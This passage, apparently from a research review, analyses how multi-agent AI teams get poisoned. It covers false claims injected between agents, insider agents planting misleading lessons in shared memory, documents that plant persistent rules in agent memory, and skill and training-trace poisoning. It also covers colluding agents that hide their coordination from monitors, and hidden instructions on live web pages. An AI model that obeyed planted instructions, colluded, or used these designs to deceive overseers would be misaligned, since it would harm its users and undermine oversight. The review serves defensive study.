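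To test the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. The fitted curves were typically off by about 3 to 7 percentage points, but the typical error rose to about 17 points for real attacks with false claims. The model therefore describes copying well, but belief is harder to predict.

The model also gives a warning sign, βρ(A) > δ, which predicts that a claim will grow at first. The spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly communication among the agents feeds back on itself. It is 4 for five agents who all read each other, 2 for a manager with four workers, and 0 for a one-way chain, where nothing returns to an earlier agent. The criterion predicts no growth in a chain, but in the codeword test, 92% of the agents in a chain ended up with the codeword because each agent passed it to the next. Xie and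 colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk, which seems right.

### Structure, position and presentation

Xie and colleagues then tested six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange the agents in a chain. CrewAI and LangGraph use a star, in which a manager hands out work and collects the results. AutoGen and CAMEL use what Xie and colleagues call a mesh, in which all agents read a shared conversation.

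In one test, Xie and colleagues put an outdated but plausible notice about a data source into the first agent's standing instructions. Every agent adopted it in five of the frameworks, and the adoption rate in LangChain was 89.2%. Making one agent a reviewer did not reliably stop the spread. However, agents have good reason to trust their standing instructions, and the attacker they consider can't change those instructions. The test therefore shows how errors spread once the team has accepted them, and it probably overstates what an outsider could do.

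In the two star teams, where the error started mattered most. An error that began with the manager had an infection rate of 100% in both teams. When it began with a worker, the rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A star is therefore dangerous if the attacker controls the manager, but it contains most errors that begin with a worker. If the manufacturer's planner managed a star team, the valve maker would gain far more from controlling the planner than from controlling the analyst.

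Xie and colleagues injected one false message at the start and measured how often the team's final product was infected (the attack success rate, or ASR). They tested the attack on data analysis, multi-step calculation and general knowledge tasks. A plainly stated false claim almost never succeeded. The main exception was MetaGPT on the calculation tasks, where the ASR was 46.7%. When the message presented the claim as official policy or as an urgent security matter, the ASR rose to between 76.7% and 100% in every framework except CrewAI, where it ranged from 31.7% to 51.7%.

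A claim's apparent authority can thus matter more than its content and position. Team structure doesn't determine the outcome either, since CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star structure but only LangGraph was almost always infected. In most of these teams, one well-presented message did nearly as much damage as any attack could, so further injections could add little. The study by Xie and colleagues excludes attackers who act at several stages and adapt as they go.

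They also argue that false claims become harder to correct over time, an effect they call consensus inertia. As evidence, they report that the number of rounds with false content before an intervention rose from 1.0 to 3.9 as the intervention moved from step 2 to step 6. That number would rise with any delay, even if late corrections worked perfectly. The idea is plausible because later work builds on earlier work, but testing it would require comparing how often early and late corrections succeed.

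### A traceable record of claims

The defence in the same study checks every message between agents before delivery. It splits the message into individual claims and compares each one with a record of claims it has already confirmed. The system passes on claims that the record supports. If the record contradicts a claim, the system blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. It treats the remaining claims as uncertain and, depending on the setting, either checks them against an outside knowledge base or passes them on with a warning label. It also stores where each claim came from and which other claims depend on it.

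Xie and colleagues tested the defence in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. The table gives averages over the three frameworks and three ways of presenting the false claim. "Usable" means the team finished the task and the result was not infected.

| Defence | Not infected | Usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim record, no outside checks | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
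| Claim record, checks on influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim record, checks on all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Guardrail on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |

The abstract's figure of at least 89% is an average, and one result was much worse. In LangGraph without outside checks, only 58.3% of the results were uninfected when the claim was presented as official policy. The guardrail in the last row prevented infection mostly by preventing the team from finishing, which is why the usable rate matters.

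When Xie and colleagues switched off blocking but kept detection, only 3.1% of results escaped infection, compared with 2.2% with no defence, so detecting false claims without blocking them barely helped. When they checked whole messages instead of individual claims, 40.0% escaped, though the rate varied widely between runs.

False claims in the record would make the system less reliable. Xie and colleagues built the outside knowledge base themselves, and the attacker did not try to corrupt it. If the valve maker got its false delivery figure confirmed, the system would start blocking true reports of late deliveries because they contradicted the record. An attacker who can work at several stages would have a strong reason to target the record first.

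### One insider, two insiders and a biased verifier

Jamshidi's study of collective hallucination tests three attacks on a team of six agents. In one, a single compromised agent injects false claims in the first round. In another, two compromised agents make consistent false claims. In the third, the attacker biases the verifier, which checks claims, so that it accepts unsupported ones. The table gives results without a defence. False adoption measures how far agents adopt incorrect claims.

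| Attack | Injected claims as a share of all claims | Wrong claims, round 1 | Wrong claims, round 5 | False adoption, round 1 | False adoption, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised agent | 10.4% | 8.2% | 14.6% | 18.3% | 15.0% |
| Two that agree | 8.3% | 7.1% | 11.2% | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Biased verifier | 12.1% | 8.9% | 16.4% | 16.7% | 18.1% |

Two insiders who backed each other up did less damage than one acting alone, but they also injected fewer claims (2,185 compared with 2,720), so this is weak evidence that false corroboration is ineffective. The setup with a biased verifier had the most injected claims, 3,140. The share of wrong claims in round 5 divided by the share of injected claims is 1.40 for one insider, 1.35 for two and 1.36 for the biased verifier. The amount of false content can therefore explain nearly all of the difference in damage.

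False adoption rose from round 1 to round 2 only with the biased verifier, and fell in the other two attacks. This fits the idea that discussion begins to correct false claims if an honest check supports the correction. But the rise is small, and no test combined the same 3,140 claims with an honest verifier.

Some of the paper's tables are also inconsistent with each other. The team's accuracy with two insiders is 90.3% in one table and 81.7% in another. Jamshidi defines the amplification factor as the hallucination rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first. The reported factors range from 1.12 to 1.45, but the round-by-round figures give 1.58 to 1.84. The order of the three attacks is the same in each case, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

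The single insider and the pair both act only through discussion, and the single insider injects in just one round. The biased verifier comes closest to full-process poisoning, because false claims enter during discussion and false verdicts enter during checking.

### Insiders who write and approve

An attacker might also corrupt the checking by controlling the agent that does it. If the analyst and the reviewer were both insiders, the analyst could write a biased entry about the valve maker for shared memory, and the reviewer could approve it. The log would show a normal entry and a normal approval, so the entry would look independently verified. This attack would affect discussion, checking and write-back.

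In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) study how to detect agents that secretly work together. In their benchmark, they train detectors on committee discussions and then test them on different tasks, including sabotaged code review and slanted news. The detectors use each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) rather than relying on the agents' messages, and combine the signals from the whole group.

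In a card game where colluding agents passed hidden signals, the best detector for each of the four models scored 0.99 to 1.00. A score of 1 means the detector ranked every collusive run above every honest one. A Claude model that read only the transcripts caught 11 of 20 collusive runs, even after seeing examples of collusion. In another environment, where nobody had told the agents to collude, they mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The detectors worked less well on this kind of collusion.

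These scores measure detection, so they don't show how far a biased entry would spread or how much the second insider adds. They do suggest that reading the discussion may not be enough to find a corrupt reviewer. The method also requires access to the models' internal workings, which a manufacturer renting agents from several vendors probably wouldn't have.

### When discussion corrects a false claim

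All three studies of spreading claims also found evidence that discussion can resist false information. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, plain false claims mostly failed, and claims that began with a worker in a star team seldom spread. In the experiments by Ju and colleagues, most benign agents did not adopt the false fact in five of the six tests, and the edited agent often moved towards the truth. Jamshidi reports that a single agent was 79.1% accurate and the undefended team of six was 81.2% accurate.

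However, longer discussions can make agents less accurate. Jamshidi's team of agents was right 86.4% of the time after one round, but only 76.2% after ten. If this holds more widely, a short exchange is enough to catch many errors, and further rounds mostly let the remaining ones spread.

The evidence on team size conflicts. The share of wrong claims in Jamshidi's undefended team rose from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve, whereas larger communities resisted better in the experiment by Ju and colleagues. The two results may not be comparable. Ju and colleagues always used one edited agent, so its share of the conversation shrank as the community grew. Jamshidi kept the adversarial conditions the same, which may mean that the amount of false content grew with the team.

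The tasks also made correction easier. Most were general-knowledge questions or calculations, and a benign agent may know that Kenny Lofton played baseball or be able to redo a sum. No model will have learned the valve maker's delivery record in training, which probably makes a false record harder to correct, like the uncheckable software claims that Park and colleagues tested. If only the analyst has information about deliveries, the other agents can ask for a source but have no facts with which to dispute the claim.

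## Experiments on shared memory

Ahn and Chang measured how much more persuasive a false claim becomes when it is retrieved from shared memory, and whether an insider benefits from being present at that point. Their attack, MIMPA, is probably the closest so far to a controlled test of two injections at different points in a workflow.

### A false lesson in a correct answer

Each MIMPA test is a sequence of eleven questions. The three agents start with an empty memory, debate ten questions for two rounds each, and then reach the target question, for which the insider's goal is a particular wrong answer. The insider isn't given the right answer, and it can't edit the memory or control what the system retrieves.

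The insider chooses up to three earlier questions that resemble the target question. It answers them properly but adds a false lesson to its response, which it limits to cases like the target. Because the lesson doesn't apply to the earlier question, the team can ignore it and still answer correctly. The system then stores the debate, including the false lesson. If the system retrieves that record for the target question, the insider points out that the lesson applies.

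In the supplier case, the analyst might help the team reach the right verdict on a bolt supplier and add a note that complaints about the valve maker's deliveries refer to another firm with a similar name. The note doesn't affect the bolt verdict, so nobody has much reason to check it.

Ahn and Chang used 100 target questions from each of three sets. MMLU-Pro mostly requires reasoning, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. The attack success rate (ASR) again covers only the questions that the team got right without an attack: 83 from MMLU-Pro, 83 from TruthfulQA and 67 from MedMCQA.

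On TruthfulQA, the system stored at least one false lesson for all 83 of those questions. It retrieved one for 80 of them, and the team then gave the attacker's answer to 66. As a chain of rates, this is

1.00 × 0.964 × 0.825 = 0.795,

so the ASR was 79.5%. The chain looked much the same on MedMCQA. On MMLU-Pro, where the team usually didn't follow the lesson, Ahn and Chang suggest that the agents could often work out the right answer again for themselves.

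### Two injections compared with one

Ahn and Chang also tested the poisoned memory and the insider's later message separately. In one condition, the memory was clean and the insider made the false claim directly while the team debated the target question. In the other, the memory was poisoned but an honest agent replaced the insider for the target question.

They repeated these experiments with G-Memory, an existing system that sorts past work into general insights, questions and full records. G-Memory gives the agents the single most similar successful record, along with three insights. It retrieved a poisoned record in 51% to 58% of the cases where one was stored, compared with 87% to 100% for the basic memory. Part of that drop probably comes from supplying one record instead of three, rather than from G-Memory's more careful organisation.

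The table gives the ASR in each condition. The "expected" column shows the result of applying the earlier formula for independent chances to the two separate rates. Ahn and Chang did not make this comparison.

| Memory and question set | Direct claim only | Poisoned memory only | Both, expected if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, MMLU-Pro | 3.6% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 32.5% |
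| Basic, TruthfulQA | 18.1% | 60.2% | 67.4% | 79.5% |
| Basic, MedMCQA | 11.9% | 49.3% | 55.3% | 79.1% |
| G-Memory, MMLU-Pro | 2.5% | 9.9% | 12.2% | 22.2% |
| G-Memory, TruthfulQA | 25.3% | 13.9% | 35.7% | 34.2% |
| G-Memory, MedMCQA | 10.5% | 18.4% | 27.0% | 39.5% |

The combined attack beat the expected rate in five of the six cases and fell short by about one question in the sixth, TruthfulQA under G-Memory. Each figure comes from a single run. The smallest excess, for MMLU-Pro with the basic memory, is about six questions out of 83 and could easily be chance. The 24-point excess on MedMCQA is much harder to attribute to chance.

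Results from a second model make chance an even less likely explanation. When Ahn and Chang repeated the experiment with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, the combined attack exceeded the expected success rate in all six cases, by about 23 to 42 percentage points. On TruthfulQA with the basic memory, for instance, the direct claim alone succeeded 2.1% of the time and the poisoned memory alone 50.0%, but the two together succeeded 92.6% of the time.

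Differences between questions are also unlikely to explain the excess, because questions vulnerable to both injections would pull the combined rate below the benchmark.

The two injections therefore seem to reinforce each other. The stored lesson makes the insider's claim look like a reminder of what the team already knows, and the insider tells the others that the lesson applies now. Both injections contain claims about the world, unlike the trigger in *AgentPoison*, so the result is more relevant to false knowledge.

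However, the combined attack contains more false content than either part alone, and all of it comes from the insider's messages. The result therefore doesn't show that an attacker would gain as much by adding a false web page or a corrupt reviewer.

### Why the stored claim was more persuasive

On a medical question about choosing a drug for a patient with heart disease, a benign agent refuted the false claim when the insider made it directly, and the team kept the right answer. When the claim came back from memory, a benign agent acknowledged the evidence for the right answer but gave the wrong one because the stored lesson covered the case. On a question about a discounted price, a benign agent correctly calculated $4,210.78 but chose the attacker's figure of $4,738.42.

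Ahn and Chang attribute this to the change in the claim's provenance. They measured the effect in Gemma 4 31B, where researchers can read the probability of each answer. Across 255 questions, benign agents with poisoned memory gave the attacker's answer an average probability of 0.61 in the first round, before reading anything from the insider. In the second round, the average rose to 0.86 if the insider pointed to the lesson and stayed about the same, at 0.59, if an honest agent replaced the insider. With a clean memory and a direct claim, it was 0.03.

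The effect is large, but provenance may not be the only cause. The benign agents read the stored lesson before they formed an opinion, and up to three copies of it stayed in their context for both rounds. They saw the insider's direct claim only in the second round. Their instructions also described each record as coming from a verified success. A cleaner test would put the same text in the same place but label it as one agent's unverified opinion.

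That label was accurate in a narrow sense, because the basic system checked each team answer against an answer key and stored only the correct ones. A correct answer confirms only the debate's conclusion, not the rest of what the agents wrote. A manufacturer has no answer key for suppliers, so its system would need a weaker test of success, perhaps whether the reviewer approved the report.

### What an auditor caught

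Ahn and Chang then gave the transcripts to an auditing agent, which ran on a somewhat larger model, and asked it to look for signs that any agent was undermining the team. The auditor read the three debates in which the insider planted the lesson and the debate on the target question. An attack counted as successful only if the auditor flagged none of these four debates.

With the basic memory, auditing cut the ASR from 32.5% to 15.7% on MMLU-Pro, from 79.5% to 45.8% on TruthfulQA, and from 79.1% to 67.2% on MedMCQA. Auditing worked worst on the medical questions, where the auditor flagged only 3.0% of planting debates. A false medical claim doesn't look suspicious to a reader who lacks the knowledge to dispute it, and a false delivery record would probably go unnoticed for the same reason.

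The auditor would be less useful in practice than these figures suggest. On MMLU-Pro, it flagged the target debate in 51.8% of cases but a planting debate in only 27.7%, so many of its warnings would have come after the team had given the wrong answer. By then, the manufacturer might already have signed the contract. Ahn and Chang also ran the auditor only on attacked sequences, so the results don't show how often it would wrongly flag an unattacked one.

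### A small memory and a known future

The insider knew the questions in advance and also benefited from a small memory, which held at most ten records when the target question arrived. If it had planted its lesson in three of the ten at random, there would still have been a 70.8% chance that at least one was among the three records most similar to the target question. By choosing similar questions, the insider raised that chance to 96.0%. In a memory of 100 records, the chance with random planting would be only about 9%, so choosing similar questions would matter far more.

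All the questions were multiple-choice, which gives the attacker a fixed wrong answer to aim for. TruthfulQA questions had only two options, so any mistake counted as a success for the attacker. This may partly explain why even the direct claim reached 25.3% on this benchmark under G-Memory. A report on a supplier can go wrong in many more ways, and an agent writing one can also mention a doubtful lesson without acting on it.

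### Getting into memory from outside

MIMPA needs an insider, but an outsider can also get content into an agent's memory if the agent reads a document the outsider prepared. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) studied a data-analysis agent that runs code it finds in documentation. Their document led the agent to build a memory with 100 ordinary records and 10 that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping the checks on a dataset, as methods that had worked before. The attack relies on the strong assumption that the attacker can get code to run on the agent's machine, and an attacker who can do that has more direct ways to cause harm.

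Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who could only publish a document and wait for a user to give it to an agent. They tested Claude Code and OpenClaw, two "harnesses", meaning the software around a language model that manages its memory, tools and sessions. The document contained an instruction to remember a rule, for example to invite an outside address whenever the agent created a calendar event. The user asked the agent a question about the document that was unrelated to this instruction.

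Across 360 documents and three models for each harness, the rule entered persistent memory in 73.7% of the trials with OpenClaw and 66.9% with Claude Code. Plain text succeeded in 99.4% of trials with OpenClaw and 91.4% with Claude Code, while images succeeded only about half the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to treat the content of an image or a PDF as untrusted because it has to open the file with a tool. Two of the models were from DeepSeek and one was from Qwen, so the results don't show how Claude Code would behave with the Claude models it normally uses.

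*MemoryDojo* follows a payload that an attacker has added to one tool result, such as an email, through five memory systems. Four stored some version of the payload in nearly every run. The fifth, Mem0, stored it 60.8% of the time. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and that step seems to have discarded the payload in many runs, although it was not designed as a defence.

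The storage step thus stopped few of these attacks, as in MIMPA. An agent has to save information without knowing what will matter later, so a system that rejected every doubtful statement would probably be much less useful.

### Retrieval and obedience

Srivastava and He found that, over 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9.1% of the memory. The agent searched by both wording and meaning, so a record needed to match well on only one of them. Srivastava and He had also written both the records and the requests, which makes a good match easier.

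They conclude that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only which records it retrieved, not what it did with them. *MemoryDojo* measured both retrieval and behaviour. It ran 93 sequences of tasks on each memory system, with several tasks after the poisoned one. With the original payloads, an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna carried out the attacker's aim in only about a quarter of the later tasks where it retrieved the poison, and in even fewer with Mem0.

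They then had a second model repeatedly rewrite the payload using feedback from practice runs. The table shows results for these improved payloads. The last column comes from a harder test in which the agents also had a long history of honest conversations in memory and switched between four kinds of work.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected in the harder test |
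|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti (graph of facts) | 100.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta (core memory and archives) | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora (facts linked to past sessions) | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

How a system searches its memory can matter more than what it stores. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the payload word for word, but its search returned only short facts that left the payload out. Memora's search, by contrast, can find a harmless fact and then return the whole session it came from, including a payload that the search itself had missed.

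The attack's success also depends on the model. With Letta, an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the poison in every later task but carried out the attacker's aim in only 15.1% of them. An agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna carried out the attacker's aim far more often, even though it retrieved the poison less often.

Most of the attacker's aims in *MemoryDojo* are unauthorised actions, such as sending a message or transferring ten dollars. Only one, recommending a particular hotel, is close to planting a false belief. Huang and colleagues also studied rules rather than beliefs. An agent might refuse to follow an instruction in an old note to send money and still believe a claim in the same note about a supplier's deliveries, so the rates for false knowledge could be higher or lower than those in these experiments.

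### Copies that the agent makes itself

*MemoryDojo* also distinguishes entries the system wrote when it first encountered the payload from entries it wrote later. If an agent retrieves the false rule, follows it, and then saves a summary of what it did, the memory holds both the original rule and an apparent example of the team applying it.

With the original payloads, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained poison included at least one of these later entries, depending on the memory system. With the improved payloads, the range was 37% to 63%. The researchers suggest that several matching entries can make a rule look like an established practice. The entries falsely corroborate the rule without any further work by the attacker, but the experiment doesn't test whether the extra copies caused the greater obedience or resulted from it.

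This is still single-point poisoning, and it weakens the case for injecting the same claim repeatedly. If the agents copy the claim themselves, an attacker who injects it again every week takes on more risk to do what the agents are already doing. MIMPA suggests that a second injection is more useful when it does something different from the first, such as telling the team when to apply a lesson.

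### How long the poison lasts

Huang and colleagues tested whether stored rules survive ordinary use. They successfully triggered the rule in a new session in 55.5% of trials with OpenClaw and 81.7% with Claude Code. These rates appear to cover only memories that already contained the rule, because for some models they exceed the storage rate. Multiplying the storage and trigger rates for each model gives a rough overall success rate of 42% for OpenClaw and 55% for Claude Code.

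They then put up to five harmless tasks between storage and trigger, using one model, both harnesses and four kinds of work. They report no consistent decline, since some rates rose and fell along the way. But after five tasks, all eight rates were lower than at the start, and their average fell from about 80% to 67%. The Drops varied widely. With Claude Code, the rate for the calendar rule fell only from 96.7% to 93.3%, while the rate for a rule about filling in forms fell from 86.7% to 50.0%.

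*MemoryDojo* covers longer periods, with up to 60 sessions in a sequence. In four of the five systems, the poison affected fewer tasks over time. In Letta, the rate stayed at around 15%, probably because Letta gives the agent a small core memory at the start of every session, whatever the task. A false rule in that core memory reaches the agent without having to compete with other memories in a search.

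Letta's position reversed in a harder test, in which the researchers filled each memory with about 48 sessions of honest conversation before the attack. Letta then retrieved the poison in only 7.9% of later tasks, compared with 55.7% in similar sequences without the history, and the agent never acted on it. The researchers suggest that the existing memories affected what Letta promoted to its core. In the other systems, the poison competed with more memories in the search, much as correct passages crowded out planted ones in the expanded databases that Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested.

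In the harder test with Memora, the poison affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45.2% of the sequences had at least one affected task. The second figure is the one that matters to the manufacturer if the attacker needs only one bad contract.

Poisoned rules are harder to counter once they are in memory than to keep out. Huang and colleagues added a reminder before and after each request, telling the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's approval. In the calendar tests, this cut the storage rate for rules in images and PDFs from between 50% and 83% to less than 7%. It worked less well for plain text, where Claude Code still stored the rule 84.4% of the time and OpenClaw 66.7%. A similar reminder to ask before acting on a stored rule made almost no difference. The attack still worked in 96.7% of trials, apparently because the agent took the stored rule for the user's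 own wish.

### Too general a lesson from real successes

Some systems condense many successful records into a "skill", a general procedure for later tasks, instead of giving agents the old records. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SkillPoison*, attack that step without falsifying any record. The attacker chooses real successes in which a shortcut happened to be appropriate and attaches notes that credit the shortcut for the result. The system then learns the shortcut but not the conditions under which it works.

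For the manufacturer, the records might come from fifteen large, long-established suppliers whose own delivery figures had turned out to be accurate. The resulting skill might instruct the agents to use suppliers' own delivery figures. The valve maker could then mislead the agents just by publishing a false figure, since they would follow the skill and use it.

Earlier attacks on skills were cruder and mostly failed. When Zhang and colleagues tried two of them on two skill-building systems, the systems rejected 24 of 36 attempts, kept part of the attacker's rule in 9, and learned the complete rule in only 3. Because these systems mainly learn from successes, an attack that spoils the original task also keeps its own rule from being learned. The attacker does better by letting the early tasks go well, as the insider in MIMPA does.

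The success rate depended strongly on the number of chosen experiences. The next table gives the rate for Trace2Skill, one of the two systems, on tests of logical inference (HANS), of whether two sentences mean the same thing (PAWS) and of programming (DS-1000). The rate counts the specific errors that the misapplied shortcut should produce.

| Chosen experiences | HANS | PAWS | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
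| 5 | 34.0% | 23.5% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 73.5% | 14.3% |
| 15 | 71.1% | 95.7% | 36.6% |

Repetition helps the attack here in a way it didn't with PoisonedRAG's planted texts, because a system that looks for patterns needs several examples to find one. The results also depend on the system: with AutoSkill, which retrieves a skill only when it seems relevant, 15 experiences produced a rate of 17.9% on PAWS instead of 95.7%.

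Zhang and colleagues' test of the attack's components suggests that verified successes alone did little, although they present the attack as poisoning through such successes. With AutoSkill, the attack cut accuracy on HANS from 94% to 24%. Accuracy was 96% when they removed the attacker's notes but kept the same experiences, and also when they kept the notes but stopped arranging the experiences to reinforce one another across different kinds of task. The attacker therefore needs a way to add misleading explanations, and a system that ignored such notes might avoid most of the harm on that test.

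A company could also easily detect the damage by testing new skills on a few problems with known answers. Under Trace2Skill, accuracy on PAWS dropped to 3.8%, far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. To stay hidden, an attacker would need a shortcut that fails less often, or only on cases the company doesn't test.

### From stored records into a new model

Companies also train new models on records of agents' work. A strong "teacher" model carries out tasks, and the developer trains a cheaper "student" on the teacher's traces, which record its inputs and actions step by step. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in the web pages and tool results that the teacher encountered. The teacher sometimes followed them and leaked private data, and those traces became training examples for the student.

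Poisoned traces made up 5% of the training data in a customer-service test and 2.3% in a web-browsing test. Before training, the student obeyed the planted instruction in 17% of the customer-service tasks and 41% of the web tasks, and these rates rose to 100% and 91.7% after training. The baseline student had not been trained on any traces, so part of the rise could come from learning to follow instructions on pages more generally. Training also made the student better at its ordinary work, which would make a developer less likely to suspect a problem.

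Filtering the traces helped only a little. In the web test, the attack had already passed two automatic quality checks. The best of four safety filters then flagged 69.3% of the poisoned web traces, but Boisvert and colleagues calculate that enough would remain to have some effect. In the customer-service test, the filter that caught the most poisoned traces found only 20.8% of them, and it also flagged about half of the harmless traces.

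The student learns to obey a certain text, not to believe something false about the world. But the fault no longer depends on any stored record. If the manufacturer found and deleted the valve maker's false entry, a team that relied on shared memory would stop seeing it, while a model trained on the old traces would need to be retrained or replaced.

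## Observations of deployed systems

It is easy to find content that people have planted on the live web for AI systems to read, but much harder to find a decision that it changed. To change a decision, the content has to be taken in by a system and last long enough to affect the outcome. Each step needs its own evidence, because a search may never find a planted page, and a chatbot may cite one only to debunk it.

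### Buttons that write to memory

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already typed in. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies had added a second request, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that stores this in its memory may favour the company in later conversations.

Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts asked the assistant to memorise whole passages of advertising. The researchers traced the practice to publicly available tools that let website owners easily add buttons with these links.

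These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many links it examined, how many people clicked one, or how many assistants stored the message, so its suggestion that the technique is already widespread goes further than the count supports. The researchers demonstrated the change in memory with an invented website, and their story about a finance chief who commits millions on poisoned advice is hypothetical. They also note that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

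The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, misstates the number of companies as over 50, apparently confusing companies with prompts. *Position* (2026), a paper on the risks of optimising content for AI search, lists another entry from the same database. According to its title, poisoned recommendations misled consumers in China. That would be an effect on decisions, but the title alone isn't enough to establish that it happened.

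The button acts directly at the write-back stage by adding an entry to the assistant's memory, which the company hopes the assistant will reuse. It doesn't depend on retrieval, because the request appears to come from the user. This is single-point poisoning, and it usually affects only the memory the assistant keeps for one person. But if the manufacturer's purchasing department shared one assistant, a single click on the valve maker's website could influence the answers everyone there gets later.

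Microsoft also warns that a second injection could build on the first. Many of the websites have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust what strangers post there. An attacker who planted the memory entry and later posted a false claim in the comments would come close to full-process poisoning. Microsoft doesn't report that anyone has done this.

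### Hidden instructions on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often live web pages contain instructions for AI systems. They searched about half of a public web archive from October 2025, covering 1.2 billion addresses, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. Reviewers then removed false matches, such as tutorials on prompt injection. Together with results from two other search services, this left 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. Most of the instructions were invisible to human readers.

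The affected pages made up about eight in every million addresses in the web archive and were on 285 of its 24.8 million hosts. These rates are tiny, though Khodayari and colleagues call the practice widespread. The rates are lower bounds, since a search for known English phrases misses unfamiliar wording and any false claim that contains no instruction.

The next table groups the instructions by apparent aim. Some have more than one.

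| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Most of these instructions have little to do with false knowledge. Many website owners seem to want AI systems to stay away from their sites. In the web archive, about 81% of the instructions came from the site's own operator. Promotional instructions are closest to poisoning, but they are concentrated on few sites, and two hosts account for all 542 instructions to cite a particular source.

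Of the archived page copies from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an instruction. Khodayari and colleagues take this as evidence that the instructions last, but they sampled only pages that still had one in October 2025, so they missed any that had disappeared before then. When they revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had gone, which suggests less durability. Both findings concern persistence on websites, not inside an agent's own store as in the laboratory tests of memory.

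The researchers tested whether models obey such instructions by giving 13 models pages containing a sample of 100 instructions, in four page formats, and asking for a summary of each page. The models followed 3.9% of the instructions when the page was in plain text and at most 1.1% in the other formats. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, 8%. In six cases, a model recognised the instruction as an attack and complied anyway. The pages were real, but the models read them in test set-ups, so the study doesn't show that any deployed agent obeyed.

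### How easily someone could alter a cited source

AI search engines may be exposed to planted content even where nobody has planted any yet. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) asked three of these engines 280 questions about political parties in the United States and Japan, five times each. They graded the cited sources by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there, with social media and personal blogs rated low, news outlets and companies medium, and universities and governments high. They counted the party's own website separately.

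Party websites supplied 61% to 63% of the citations in answers about Japan, but only 27% to 44% in answers about the United States. In the paper's summary, low-barrier sources account for about 30% of citations, but only Gemini's US result, 30.9%, fits that figure. Gemini's share for Japan was 19.9%. The share for OpenAI's engine was 7.2% for Japan and, based on its other US figures, at most about 8% for the US. An attacker who can only post on forums would reach some engines much more easily than others.

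The wording of the answers also tended to match low-barrier sources less closely than official ones. Low-barrier sources may therefore have influenced the answers less than their share of citations suggests. Similarly, research agents in the agenda-seeding experiment cited promotional pages without adopting their advice.

A follow-up study, *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu, 2026), examined 3,861 answers and varied the user information given to the engines. Users' political leaning and knowledge made little difference to which sources were cited. The engines that cited few official pages had also received few from the search step, so search results seem to affect citations more than the model's selection among them does. If so, an attacker has little need to tailor pages to different readers and more reason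 to improve the pages' search ranking.

Neither study planted anything or looked for planted content, so they measure opportunity, as the WARP study did for commercial research agents.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign of this kind is the Pravda network, a group of websites that pose as news outlets and spread pro-Kremlin material. In *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, report nearly 300 active sites, which published 6.3 million articles in 2025 and repeated 115 false claims.

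The idea that the articles are meant for AI systems is partly an inference. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suspected the sites were written for machines because they were so awkward for human readers, and it named the practice "LLM grooming". Its researchers' article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers only to "potential intent". NewsGuard also cites a talk in Moscow in which the propagandist John Mark Dougan told Russian officials that pushing their narratives could change AI worldwide.

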